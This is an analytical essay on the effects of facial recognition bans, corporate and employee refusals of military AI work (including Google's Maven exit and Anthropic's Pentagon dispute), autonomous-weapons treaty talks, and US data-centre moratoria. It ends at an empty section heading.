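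Hungary was the first serious test of the EU's limits on police facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament banned Budapest's Pride march and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. Attending a banned march was a minor offence, far below the EU's four-year sentence threshold, so live identification would have been illegal. The dispute was whether the Hungarian system counted as live, since police sent still images to a forensic institute for matching. Civil liberties groups said the matching was fast enough to count as live and asked the European Commission to intervene. More than 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and the police later said they would not pursue them.

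Live facial recognition was rare in the EU before the AI Act's ban, so the ban ended few existing programmes, though it may have prevented many new ones. London's Metropolitan Police, outside the EU, made more than 900 arrests with the help of live scans in the year to September 2025. British police were enthusiastic about the technology long before the AI Act, so police in Paris or Madrid might not have done the same, but the Met's record shows that a large European force would use it heavily if it could.

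### Crime, arrests and mistakes

The strongest evidence that facial recognition reduces crime comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a study of 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. The cities adopted the technology at different times, and the study compared the change in violence after a city adopted it with the change over the same years in cities that had not (difference-in-differences). It found that homicide and other felony violence fell after adoption, without an increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. The reductions were larger in cities that adopted the technology earlier.

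The 268-city study takes this last result as a sign that the benefits grow over time, but there are reasons to doubt it. The earliest adopters had the weakest software. Government tests found that the best algorithms failed 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, and those of the late 1990s were far worse. Departments that bought facial recognition early may also have been better funded or quicker to adopt other methods that reduced crime. Finally, common versions of the statistical method can give misleading results when an effect grows over time, because they compare later adopters with early ones that are still changing.

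Police also probably ran too few searches to have a large effect on crime. Detroit had more than 10,000 violent crimes in 2020, but its police ran 115 facial recognition searches, which produced about 70 possible matches. Even if every match had led to the right person, the software would have helped with fewer than 1% of those crimes. It could have deterred other crimes, but only if potential offenders knew about it, and police rarely advertised their searches.

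*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, reached a less favourable conclusion about race. It compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of the technology was associated with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. Data from a single year cannot easily show whether the software caused the disparity or whether departments with large disparities were more likely to buy it. The 268-city study reduces this problem by following cities over time, but its finding on race covered only violent offences.

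Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that police clearance rates fell significantly after cities completely banned facial recognition. A clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arresting and charging somebody. The declines were similar across races and genders.

That fall is hard to attribute to the bans. Cities passed most of them between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic, the protests and a wave of police resignations were disrupting investigations across the country. The cities that banned facial recognition were often those with the largest protests, and their councils often restricted the police in other ways, as Austin's did. Even Detroit ran few searches, so it is also unclear how a ban could cause a large drop.

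Kim and Joo say the uniform decrease challenges assumptions about bias in the technology. However, clearance rates are a poor measure of such bias, because a crime normally counts as solved if police arrest and charge an innocent person, even if prosecutors later drop the case. A mistaken match can therefore raise the clearance rate.

*Facing Facts* (Latkowski, 2024), a Georgetown University thesis, examined the effect of facial recognition bans on policing. Taliaferro's thesis at the University of Virginia compared crime in eight Massachusetts cities and towns that had bans with crime in others, and crime in 14 cities nationwide before and after their bans. Most types of crime showed no statistically significant change. Property damage increased after bans, but car theft fell.

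Testing many types of crime is likely to produce a few apparent effects by chance, and Taliaferro's car theft result looks like one. In a University of Chicago thesis, Gao found that car theft in Chicago was lower when police used facial recognition, the opposite of what Taliaferro's result implies. Gao found no relationship for the other crimes examined, including homicide and robbery. The studies do not show that banning the technology makes a city noticeably more dangerous, but they are too weak to rule out a small effect.

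The known mistakes are few but serious. In 2024 MacMillan counted at least seven Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, six of them Black. By 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 14, while FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported at least nine as of March. These counts include only cases that became public. Police often do not tell defendants about a search, so some people may never learn that facial recognition contributed to their arrest.

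In several of these cases the police ignored obvious evidence that they had the wrong person. In 2023 Detroit officers held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Detroit's settlement addresses this kind of error by requiring evidence beyond a facial recognition match. A rule like that may prevent most wrongful arrests without a ban, but it doesn't address objections to the surveillance itself.

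### Immigration agents and total use

Federal agencies now use facial recognition on a much larger scale than the city police departments at the center of disputes over it. Agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection can point a phone at somebody in the street, and an app called Mobile Fortify shows personal details and whether the government has ordered that person's deportation. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has made mistakes and that agents have also scanned American citizens.

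Minneapolis banned its own police from using facial recognition in February 2021. Early in 2026 the federal government sent thousands of immigration agents to the city and the rest of Minnesota, and they used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify throughout the operation. The city estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that such tools expand immigration enforcement into surveillance of whole communities, including citizens. The Minneapolis ban could not stop the agents from using the app, because a city has no authority over how federal agents do their work.

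ICE also plans to give local police a similar app. It would search about 250 million images held by the Department of Homeland Security and could go to more than 1,200 departments in 32 states, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). An ACLU lawyer told Cox that the system would keep people's data for 15 years. Cities with bans are unlikely to take part, since many also limit their cooperation with ICE, but the plan could give the technology to many small departments that have never bought it.

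Total use of facial recognition in the United States has almost certainly grown since 2019 despite the bans. Very little of that growth came from bans pushing searches to other agencies. Leander's police took over some of Austin's searches, but immigration agents would probably have used the technology whether or not any city had banned it, since they were not doing work that San Francisco or Minneapolis had given up. The bans may have kept total use slightly lower than it would have been, but they covered too few police forces to change the national trend.

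In September 2026 Democrats in Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would stop federal agencies from identifying people by their faces, voices, gait or other lasting physical characteristics. Courts could not admit information that agencies had collected in violation of the act, and people whose data the agencies had used unlawfully could sue. Only another act of Congress could end the prohibition, so it would work as a ban despite being called a moratorium.

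IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the bill would also make some grants to states and cities conditional on similar moratoriums. That could spread the restrictions to places where local campaigners have never won a vote. But the bill's sponsors first introduced it in 2020, and neither chamber has ever passed it. President Trump is unlikely to sign a law that would take Mobile Fortify away from immigration agents, and the bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

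Campaigners have better prospects with private businesses in New York City. Madison Square Garden, an arena in Manhattan, has used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. Its sister venue, Radio City Music Hall, refused to admit a mother accompanying a group of Girl Scouts, because of where she worked. Many shops in the city also use the technology. Elsewhere, federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system repeatedly mistook customers for shoplifters.

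The New York bill would bar stores, arenas and other businesses open to the public from identifying customers by their faces, voices, fingerprints or other biometric features. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the city. By August 2026 the bill had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, but the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had not endorsed it, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). The bill would not restrict the city's police, who have used facial recognition since 2011.

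## Refusing to build AI for the military

Google's employees forced their company to give up a military contract two years before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of facial recognition to police. Other companies took over the work, and it grew into one of the US military's main AI systems. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried a narrower refusal, working with the military but ruling out two uses of its model, Claude. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a security risk.

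### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It planned to use software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Google signed an 18-month contract that September to supply AI tools for the project. According to Fortune (2018), the deal was part of an effort by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to win government customers from Amazon and Microsoft.

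Google's military contract became public in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The Intercept (2018) reported that about a dozen people resigned and more than 700 academics signed a letter supporting the employees. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. The protesters still objected to helping with surveillance that could end in a lethal strike.

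On 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She conceded that the backlash had driven the decision, according to a Gizmodo report cited by The Washington Times (2018). Few companies admit that protest drove a decision, so the link is unusually clear in this case.

A week later Google published AI principles. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) connected the episode to the wider debate about autonomous weapons. The principles seem to have influenced at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work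 would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications.

### Who took over Maven

Google was easy to replace, since other technology giants had wanted the Maven contract from the start, according to The Intercept (2019). Palantir, a data analysis company, stepped in soon after Google left and has been the project's main industry partner since, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. Amazon, Microsoft and the defence start-up Anduril also took on Maven work. Google did not leave completely, because it let its successor run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service.

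In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the limit by $795 million because it expected many more military users, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Maven now combines data from many sensors on a digital map and helps officers choose targets. Tom's Hardware reported that it helped American forces process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. It also reported more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. But Palantir's technology chief had told Congress in 2024 that there were already "tens of thousands", so the user figures are too unreliable to measure growth precisely. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that by March 2026 every regional command used the system and the Pentagon was making it a permanent budget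 item.

How much Google's withdrawal reduced Maven depends on Google's share of the work and the fraction of that share that others took over, and neither figure is public. Google was one of several contractors on a largely secret project, and outsiders cannot tell how closely its successors matched its image analysis or how long they took. If Google had done a fifth of the work and others replaced nine-tenths of that, Maven would have shrunk by 2%. The programme later grew, but it might have grown faster with Google's engineers, so its growth does not prove that others replaced all of Google's work. Still, several rivals were competing for the contract, so the lasting reduction was probably small.

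The same refusal would be more disruptive today. The Pentagon awarded Palantir's 2024 contract on a sole-source basis, without considering rival bids, according to the procurement database HigherGov. If Palantir's employees now forced the company to withdraw, the military would have to replace a system that its commanders use every day.

It is harder to judge whether Google lost influence by leaving. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, complained that the protesters ignored the lives that better analysis of drone footage could save. Google might also have used its position to ask for limits on how the military used the results. Anthropic later got such limits into its own terms, so Google might have succeeded. But Google's managers had taken the contract to win more government business, and there is little sign that they planned to bargain over how the military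 fought.

Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 the company replaced its principles with a version that no longer listed uses it would refuse. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but under the new wording it can decide case by case which uses to refuse.

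By May 2026, Google had a new AI contract with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, thought Google's staff now had little power to stop it. In 2018, Google did almost no military work and was hiring engineers who could easily work elsewhere. By 2026, its main competitors were all selling AI to the military.

### A boycott in Korea and a cut-off in Israel

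In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities, opened an AI research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean media reported that its projects included armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. More than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries announced in April that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until it promised not to develop weapons that lacked "meaningful human control", according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*.

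KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied within hours that the university had no intention of developing "killer robots" and would do no research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, the Australian computer scientist who organised the boycott, told CNN that he still had "a few question marks", but the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April, less than a week after it began (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

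The boycott worked quickly because KAIST wanted to be an international research university and gave up little by promising not to develop autonomous weapons. Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* reports that KAIST denied planning such weapons when first contacted, so the boycott may have produced a public commitment without stopping any project. The research centre stayed open, outsiders had no right to inspect it, and the promise did not bind Hanwha.

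In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services that the Israeli military was already using. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for months. The company opened a review, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and on 25 September "ceased and disabled" some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, as its president, Brad Smith, put it in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

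By then the unit had probably moved the recordings out of a Dutch data centre. It seems to have done so within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. Lawfare reported that Israeli officials told local media the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, so it suffered no damage. Officials had good reason to play down any disruption, but moving data before a cut-off is not difficult. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft also continued to supply other products to the Israeli defence ministry.

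The surveillance therefore probably continued with little interruption. The more lasting effect may be higher expectations of cloud companies. Microsoft showed that it could investigate a military customer and switch off a service when the customer violated its terms, which makes it harder for other providers to claim that they can't.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for them, allowing work like foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

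That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, so a promise to obey existing law would not protect Americans from them.

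On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use an emergency production law to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The law behind such designations is meant to stop an adversary from sabotaging military systems.

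Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won 2–1 |
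| On the security risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion |
| On the Constitution | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process | Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit |

The two rulings conflict in their reasoning, but both can apply at once. The August ruling blocked the government-wide order and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The September ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those contractors supply, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains.

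On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

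### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses a weapon, and that officials cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might object. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the military could call them for permission to make an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

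Anthropic replies that it never tried to direct operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation Michael mentioned, and he repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier. The court in California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The company's limits existed only in a contract, whereas Microsoft could switch off Unit 8200's services because they ran in its own data centres.

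The Pentagon could reasonably want a supplier that accepted its terms, and even the judge who ruled against it agreed that it could choose one. Its claim that Anthropic was a security risk is much weaker. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a contract, "I think we are very close here." Within weeks, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

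The government's better argument is that nobody fully understands how these models behave, so a military has to trust whoever trains them. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that this unpredictability and lack of trust could justify the supply-risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic itself had cited Claude's unreliability as a reason not to let it kill. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than similar models, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only remaining argument.

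Most outside groups that filed briefs in the Washington case supported Anthropic, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google. They did not all share its views on weapons. Technology trade associations worried that the government could do the same to their members. People who oppose military AI altogether can object that Anthropic refused very little, since its terms still allowed intelligence work and cyberattacks. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Maven had also come to use Anthropic's technology, so the company was helping with the project that Google's staff had refused.

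### The suppliers that replaced Anthropic

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's technology for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it nevertheless ruled out mass domestic surveillance and AI-directed autonomous weapons, through technical safeguards and references to existing law and policy. It strengthened the wording on surveillance a few days later. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so new suppliers had little room to demand stricter limits.

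The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude, but it is not publicly known whether the military has used another company's model for either of the two uses Anthropic refused. Little of that activity may have moved elsewhere if OpenAI's limits work as the company says, but almost all of it may have if the limits only repeat laws that the government can interpret or change.

Anthropic seems to have lost little influence over those two uses by refusing. Hegseth wanted the limits gone either way, so accepting his terms would have ended them too. If it had stayed, Anthropic could have kept advising officials and perhaps persuaded some to be careful, but it could not have checked what they did. The dispute also had some effect on the rules. By July 2026, the next annual defence bill in Congress included language that would stop the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk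 for declining contract terms.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Smaller companies might not survive such pressure. Anthropic also had a product that officials still wanted after they had banned it, which Google did not have in 2018.

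### The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

A treaty could bind every supplier in the countries that joined. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. They hoped to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control before such weapons became common. Many supporters now favour a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons, especially those that target people, and regulate the rest.

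Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention on conventional weapons whose consensus rule blocked a landmine ban in 1996. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons and three voted against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

At the Geneva conference that ended on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for killer robots, but the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement"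 but admitted that people could take a more negative view.

Supporters could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as the landmine campaign did. The countries developing the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join, so the treaty would have to influence them through stigma. Campaigners have one advantage that the opponents of landmines lacked. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, so most armies would not have to give up weapons they already rely on.

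Verification would be harder than for landmines, because the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person approved the strike. A software update could also remove a drone's need for human approval, so inspectors who counted drones would learn little unless governments also let them examine the code and the records of each attack.

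## Local moratoria on data centres

A county can refuse every company that wants to build there, whereas Google's employees could refuse only their own work, which other companies took over. AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of computer chips, and nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned new ones by October 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). These local pauses delayed very little of the computing capacity due to open in 2027. Statewide pauses threaten more of the capacity planned for 2028, and the backlash has helped change who pays for the power and equipment that data centres need.

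### Why a county can stop a data centre

A data centre developer needs suitably zoned land, building permits, a grid connection and usually water for cooling. Backup generators and construction run-off can also require environmental permits. In the United States, cities and counties make most zoning and building decisions, while states issue many of the environmental permits and can delay grid connections.

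By August 2026 Texas had received requests for 474 gigawatts (GW) of new power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to the law firm Foley's guide *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). One GW, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), can supply about a million American homes, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Developers often request more power than they will use, but residents have good reason to ask who would pay for the new power lines.

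Most local objections are about bills, water, noise or land, not AI. A draft law in Memphis, Tennessee, lists effects on electricity, water, traffic, lighting and vibration, among others. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply when it paused data centres until 2031. Some national politicians also worry about AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a nationwide pause on building data centres, mentions the economy, privacy, children's mental health and "existential threats".

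The two motives are hard to separate in polls. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Mawson, 2026, *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*). The figure covers both subjects and doesn't show which side the voters were on.

### From county pauses to state ones

Local governments passed more than 300 bans and moratoria between 2023 and June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Most are pauses that give officials time to write standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). A few places have gone further, including Woodford County, which passed Kentucky's first permanent ban.

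Many governments acted before anyone had applied to build a data centre. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring communities. Boise, Idaho, paused "mega data centers" on 10 November, although it had no applications to build one.

Four states also tried to stop or slow construction in 2026.

| State | What it covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | New data centres of 20 MW or more | Until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill |
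| New York | Environmental permits for projects of 50 MW or more | One year from July 2026 |
| Texas | Grid connections from 3 August, environmental permits from 21 September | Permit reviews resumed in November |
| Oregon | State land, then air and water-discharge permits from 9 October | Until July 2027 |

Maine's legislature passed its moratorium bill in April, mostly with Democratic votes. The bill would also have created a council to study electricity demand and how to protect households from higher bills, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, wanted an exemption for a data centre planned at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. Lawmakers refused, she vetoed the bill, and they failed to override the veto.

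New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data centre permits in June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, but on 14 July she issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to impose a moratorium. At the time, projects seeking grid connections in the state, including data centres, needed more than 12 GW in total. The order is easier to reverse than a law, because a governor can withdraw it without a vote.

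The Texas pause is the most surprising, because Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had worked to make the state a centre of the industry. In October two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the state's environmental agency was still approving some construction permits for data centres despite the pause. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

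Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the agency that the state's grid operator had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities, and the agency resumed its reviews. The grid operator had not yet published its findings, which were due on 10 December.

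Voters in 13 states also faced at least 50 ballot measures on data centres during 2026. By 4 November they had decided 47 of them and chosen tighter control in 46, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, citing the election website Ballotpedia. Those 46 results include votes against proposals that would have encouraged data centres as well as votes for new limits. The measures mostly reached the ballot where people were already arguing about data centres, so opinion in the country as a whole is probably less one-sided.

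### How much capacity the pauses delayed

The most detailed estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 data centres for chip suppliers, investors and the large cloud companies. Its analysts checked each project in areas with local pauses and found about 21 GW of planned capacity, but they expected the pauses to delay only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Most of the other projects already had some protection from the new rules or would not need the affected permit until the pause had ended (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*).

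The table compares that 2.3 GW with what the same firm expects companies to build. The worldwide figure comes from *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026).

| Planned capacity | GW | Delayed 2.3 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| In areas with local pauses (October 2026) | 21 | 11% |
| Opening in the United States in 2027 | 38 | 6% |
| Opening worldwide in 2027 | more than 50 | under 5% |

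If all three delayed projects had been due in 2027 and no other sites replaced the lost capacity, the United States would open about 6% less data-centre capacity that year. If other sites replaced half of it, the reduction would be about 3%. The companies would still get the delayed buildings later.

SemiAnalysis may be too optimistic about construction. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 GW worldwide in 2027, which would make the delayed share about 9%. Sightline, another research firm, counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity in 2025, a record, so the forecasts for 2027 would require construction to speed up greatly. The estimate also leaves out the Texas permit pause and any projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

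Other trackers report figures that sound far larger. Data Center Watch, which sells reports on the political risks of data centre projects, counts the value of projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Press coverage listed in its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) puts the total at $68 billion. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports at least $260 billion in cancellations that local opposition "accompanied", though opposition may not have caused them all. Both totals use announced investment, some of which would never have happened even without opposition. A developer may also consider several sites for one data centre, so losing a site does not always mean losing the project.

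The trackers have different reasons to exaggerate because they serve different customers. A firm that sells growth forecasts to chip suppliers benefits if the boom looks secure, while one that sells warnings about political risk benefits if opposition looks powerful. SemiAnalysis's estimate is more useful here because it takes into account whether a pause would delay each project.

Counts of local moratoria vary depending on what they include. *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*, from the investor's newsletter Interconnected, listed 183 in August, when other counts had passed 300. Its count was lower because it tracked active moratoria, while the larger totals went back to 2023 and included permanent bans.

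The widely repeated claim that half the American data centre capacity planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled had little to do with local opposition. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces it to a Bloomberg article about a shortage of Chinese electrical parts.

### Why 2028 is less secure

About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November 2026, and a pause on permits usually comes too late to stop such projects. But SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add another 62.2 GW in 2028, and developers had not started building most of it. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the 2028 total, or about 18 GW. A new Texas pause that pushed half of this into 2029 would delay about 9 GW, roughly four times as much as all the local pauses had delayed.

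That could happen if Hinojosa keeps her promise after taking office in January 2027. The legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May, so a pause until new laws pass could last for months. But the agency has resumed reviewing applications, and developers have a reason to get their permits before she takes office.

Mawson reports that analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. This is the share that pauses could affect, not a forecast of how much they would stop. Investors were alarmed, and an index of semiconductor shares fell 12.75% in the week of the elections. However, chip shares had been falling for some time, and analysts also blamed borrowing costs and doubts about whether AI would earn enough.

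### Where the projects go

Developers can avoid most local pauses by choosing another county. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that cities and their suburbs have passed most of the bans, while two-thirds of new facilities are going up outside metropolitan areas. Bans may be pushing projects into the countryside, but rural land is also cheaper, and the figures don't show how many projects moved because of a ban. There is also no reliable public estimate of how much capacity has moved abroad.

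A shortage of chips would make it easier for companies to move planned computing from a blocked site to another. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the supply of memory and processors could limit computing more than the supply of buildings in 2027 and 2028. If so, a company that loses one site could put its chips in another that would otherwise have been partly empty, and the total amount of computing would barely change.

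A town that refuses a data centre may still end up near one. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's rules do not apply. If a refusal pushes a project into a neighbouring town, the town that refused loses the tax revenue and any chance to negotiate, but may still share the strain on power and water. This problem shrinks as pauses spread to whole states, because developers then have to move much further.

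### Concessions on power, taxes and secrecy

Opponents have won some changes without stopping construction. In March 2026 technology companies signed voluntary "ratepayer protection pledges" with the White House, promising to buy, bring or build the power for their data centres so that ordinary customers would not pay for it. Maine ended its tax incentives for data centres even though its moratorium failed, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). New York combined its pause with plans to reconsider tax breaks for developers and make developers contribute to grid upgrades.

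In June, two months before his pause, Abbott reversed his earlier stance and called for laws requiring new data centres to add power generation to the Texas grid and pay for their own infrastructure (FOX 4, *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*). Amazon's cloud business and Google have begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept details of their projects from the public.

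It is hard to tell how many of these concessions resulted from the campaigns. Rising electricity prices gave politicians a reason to act regardless, and the White House pledges came before most of the local pauses. Still, a company has more reason to offer money to a town that can refuse its data centre. Some concessions also worsen other problems. A data centre with its own gas generators puts less strain on the grid but causes more air pollution nearby, which was one of the Texan protesters' complaints.

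Barkin and colleagues are much less worried about such conditions than about pauses, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and carry on. The largest companies can afford to do this. Moody's, a credit rating agency, expected six of them to make $785 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment.

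### The argument over blanket pauses

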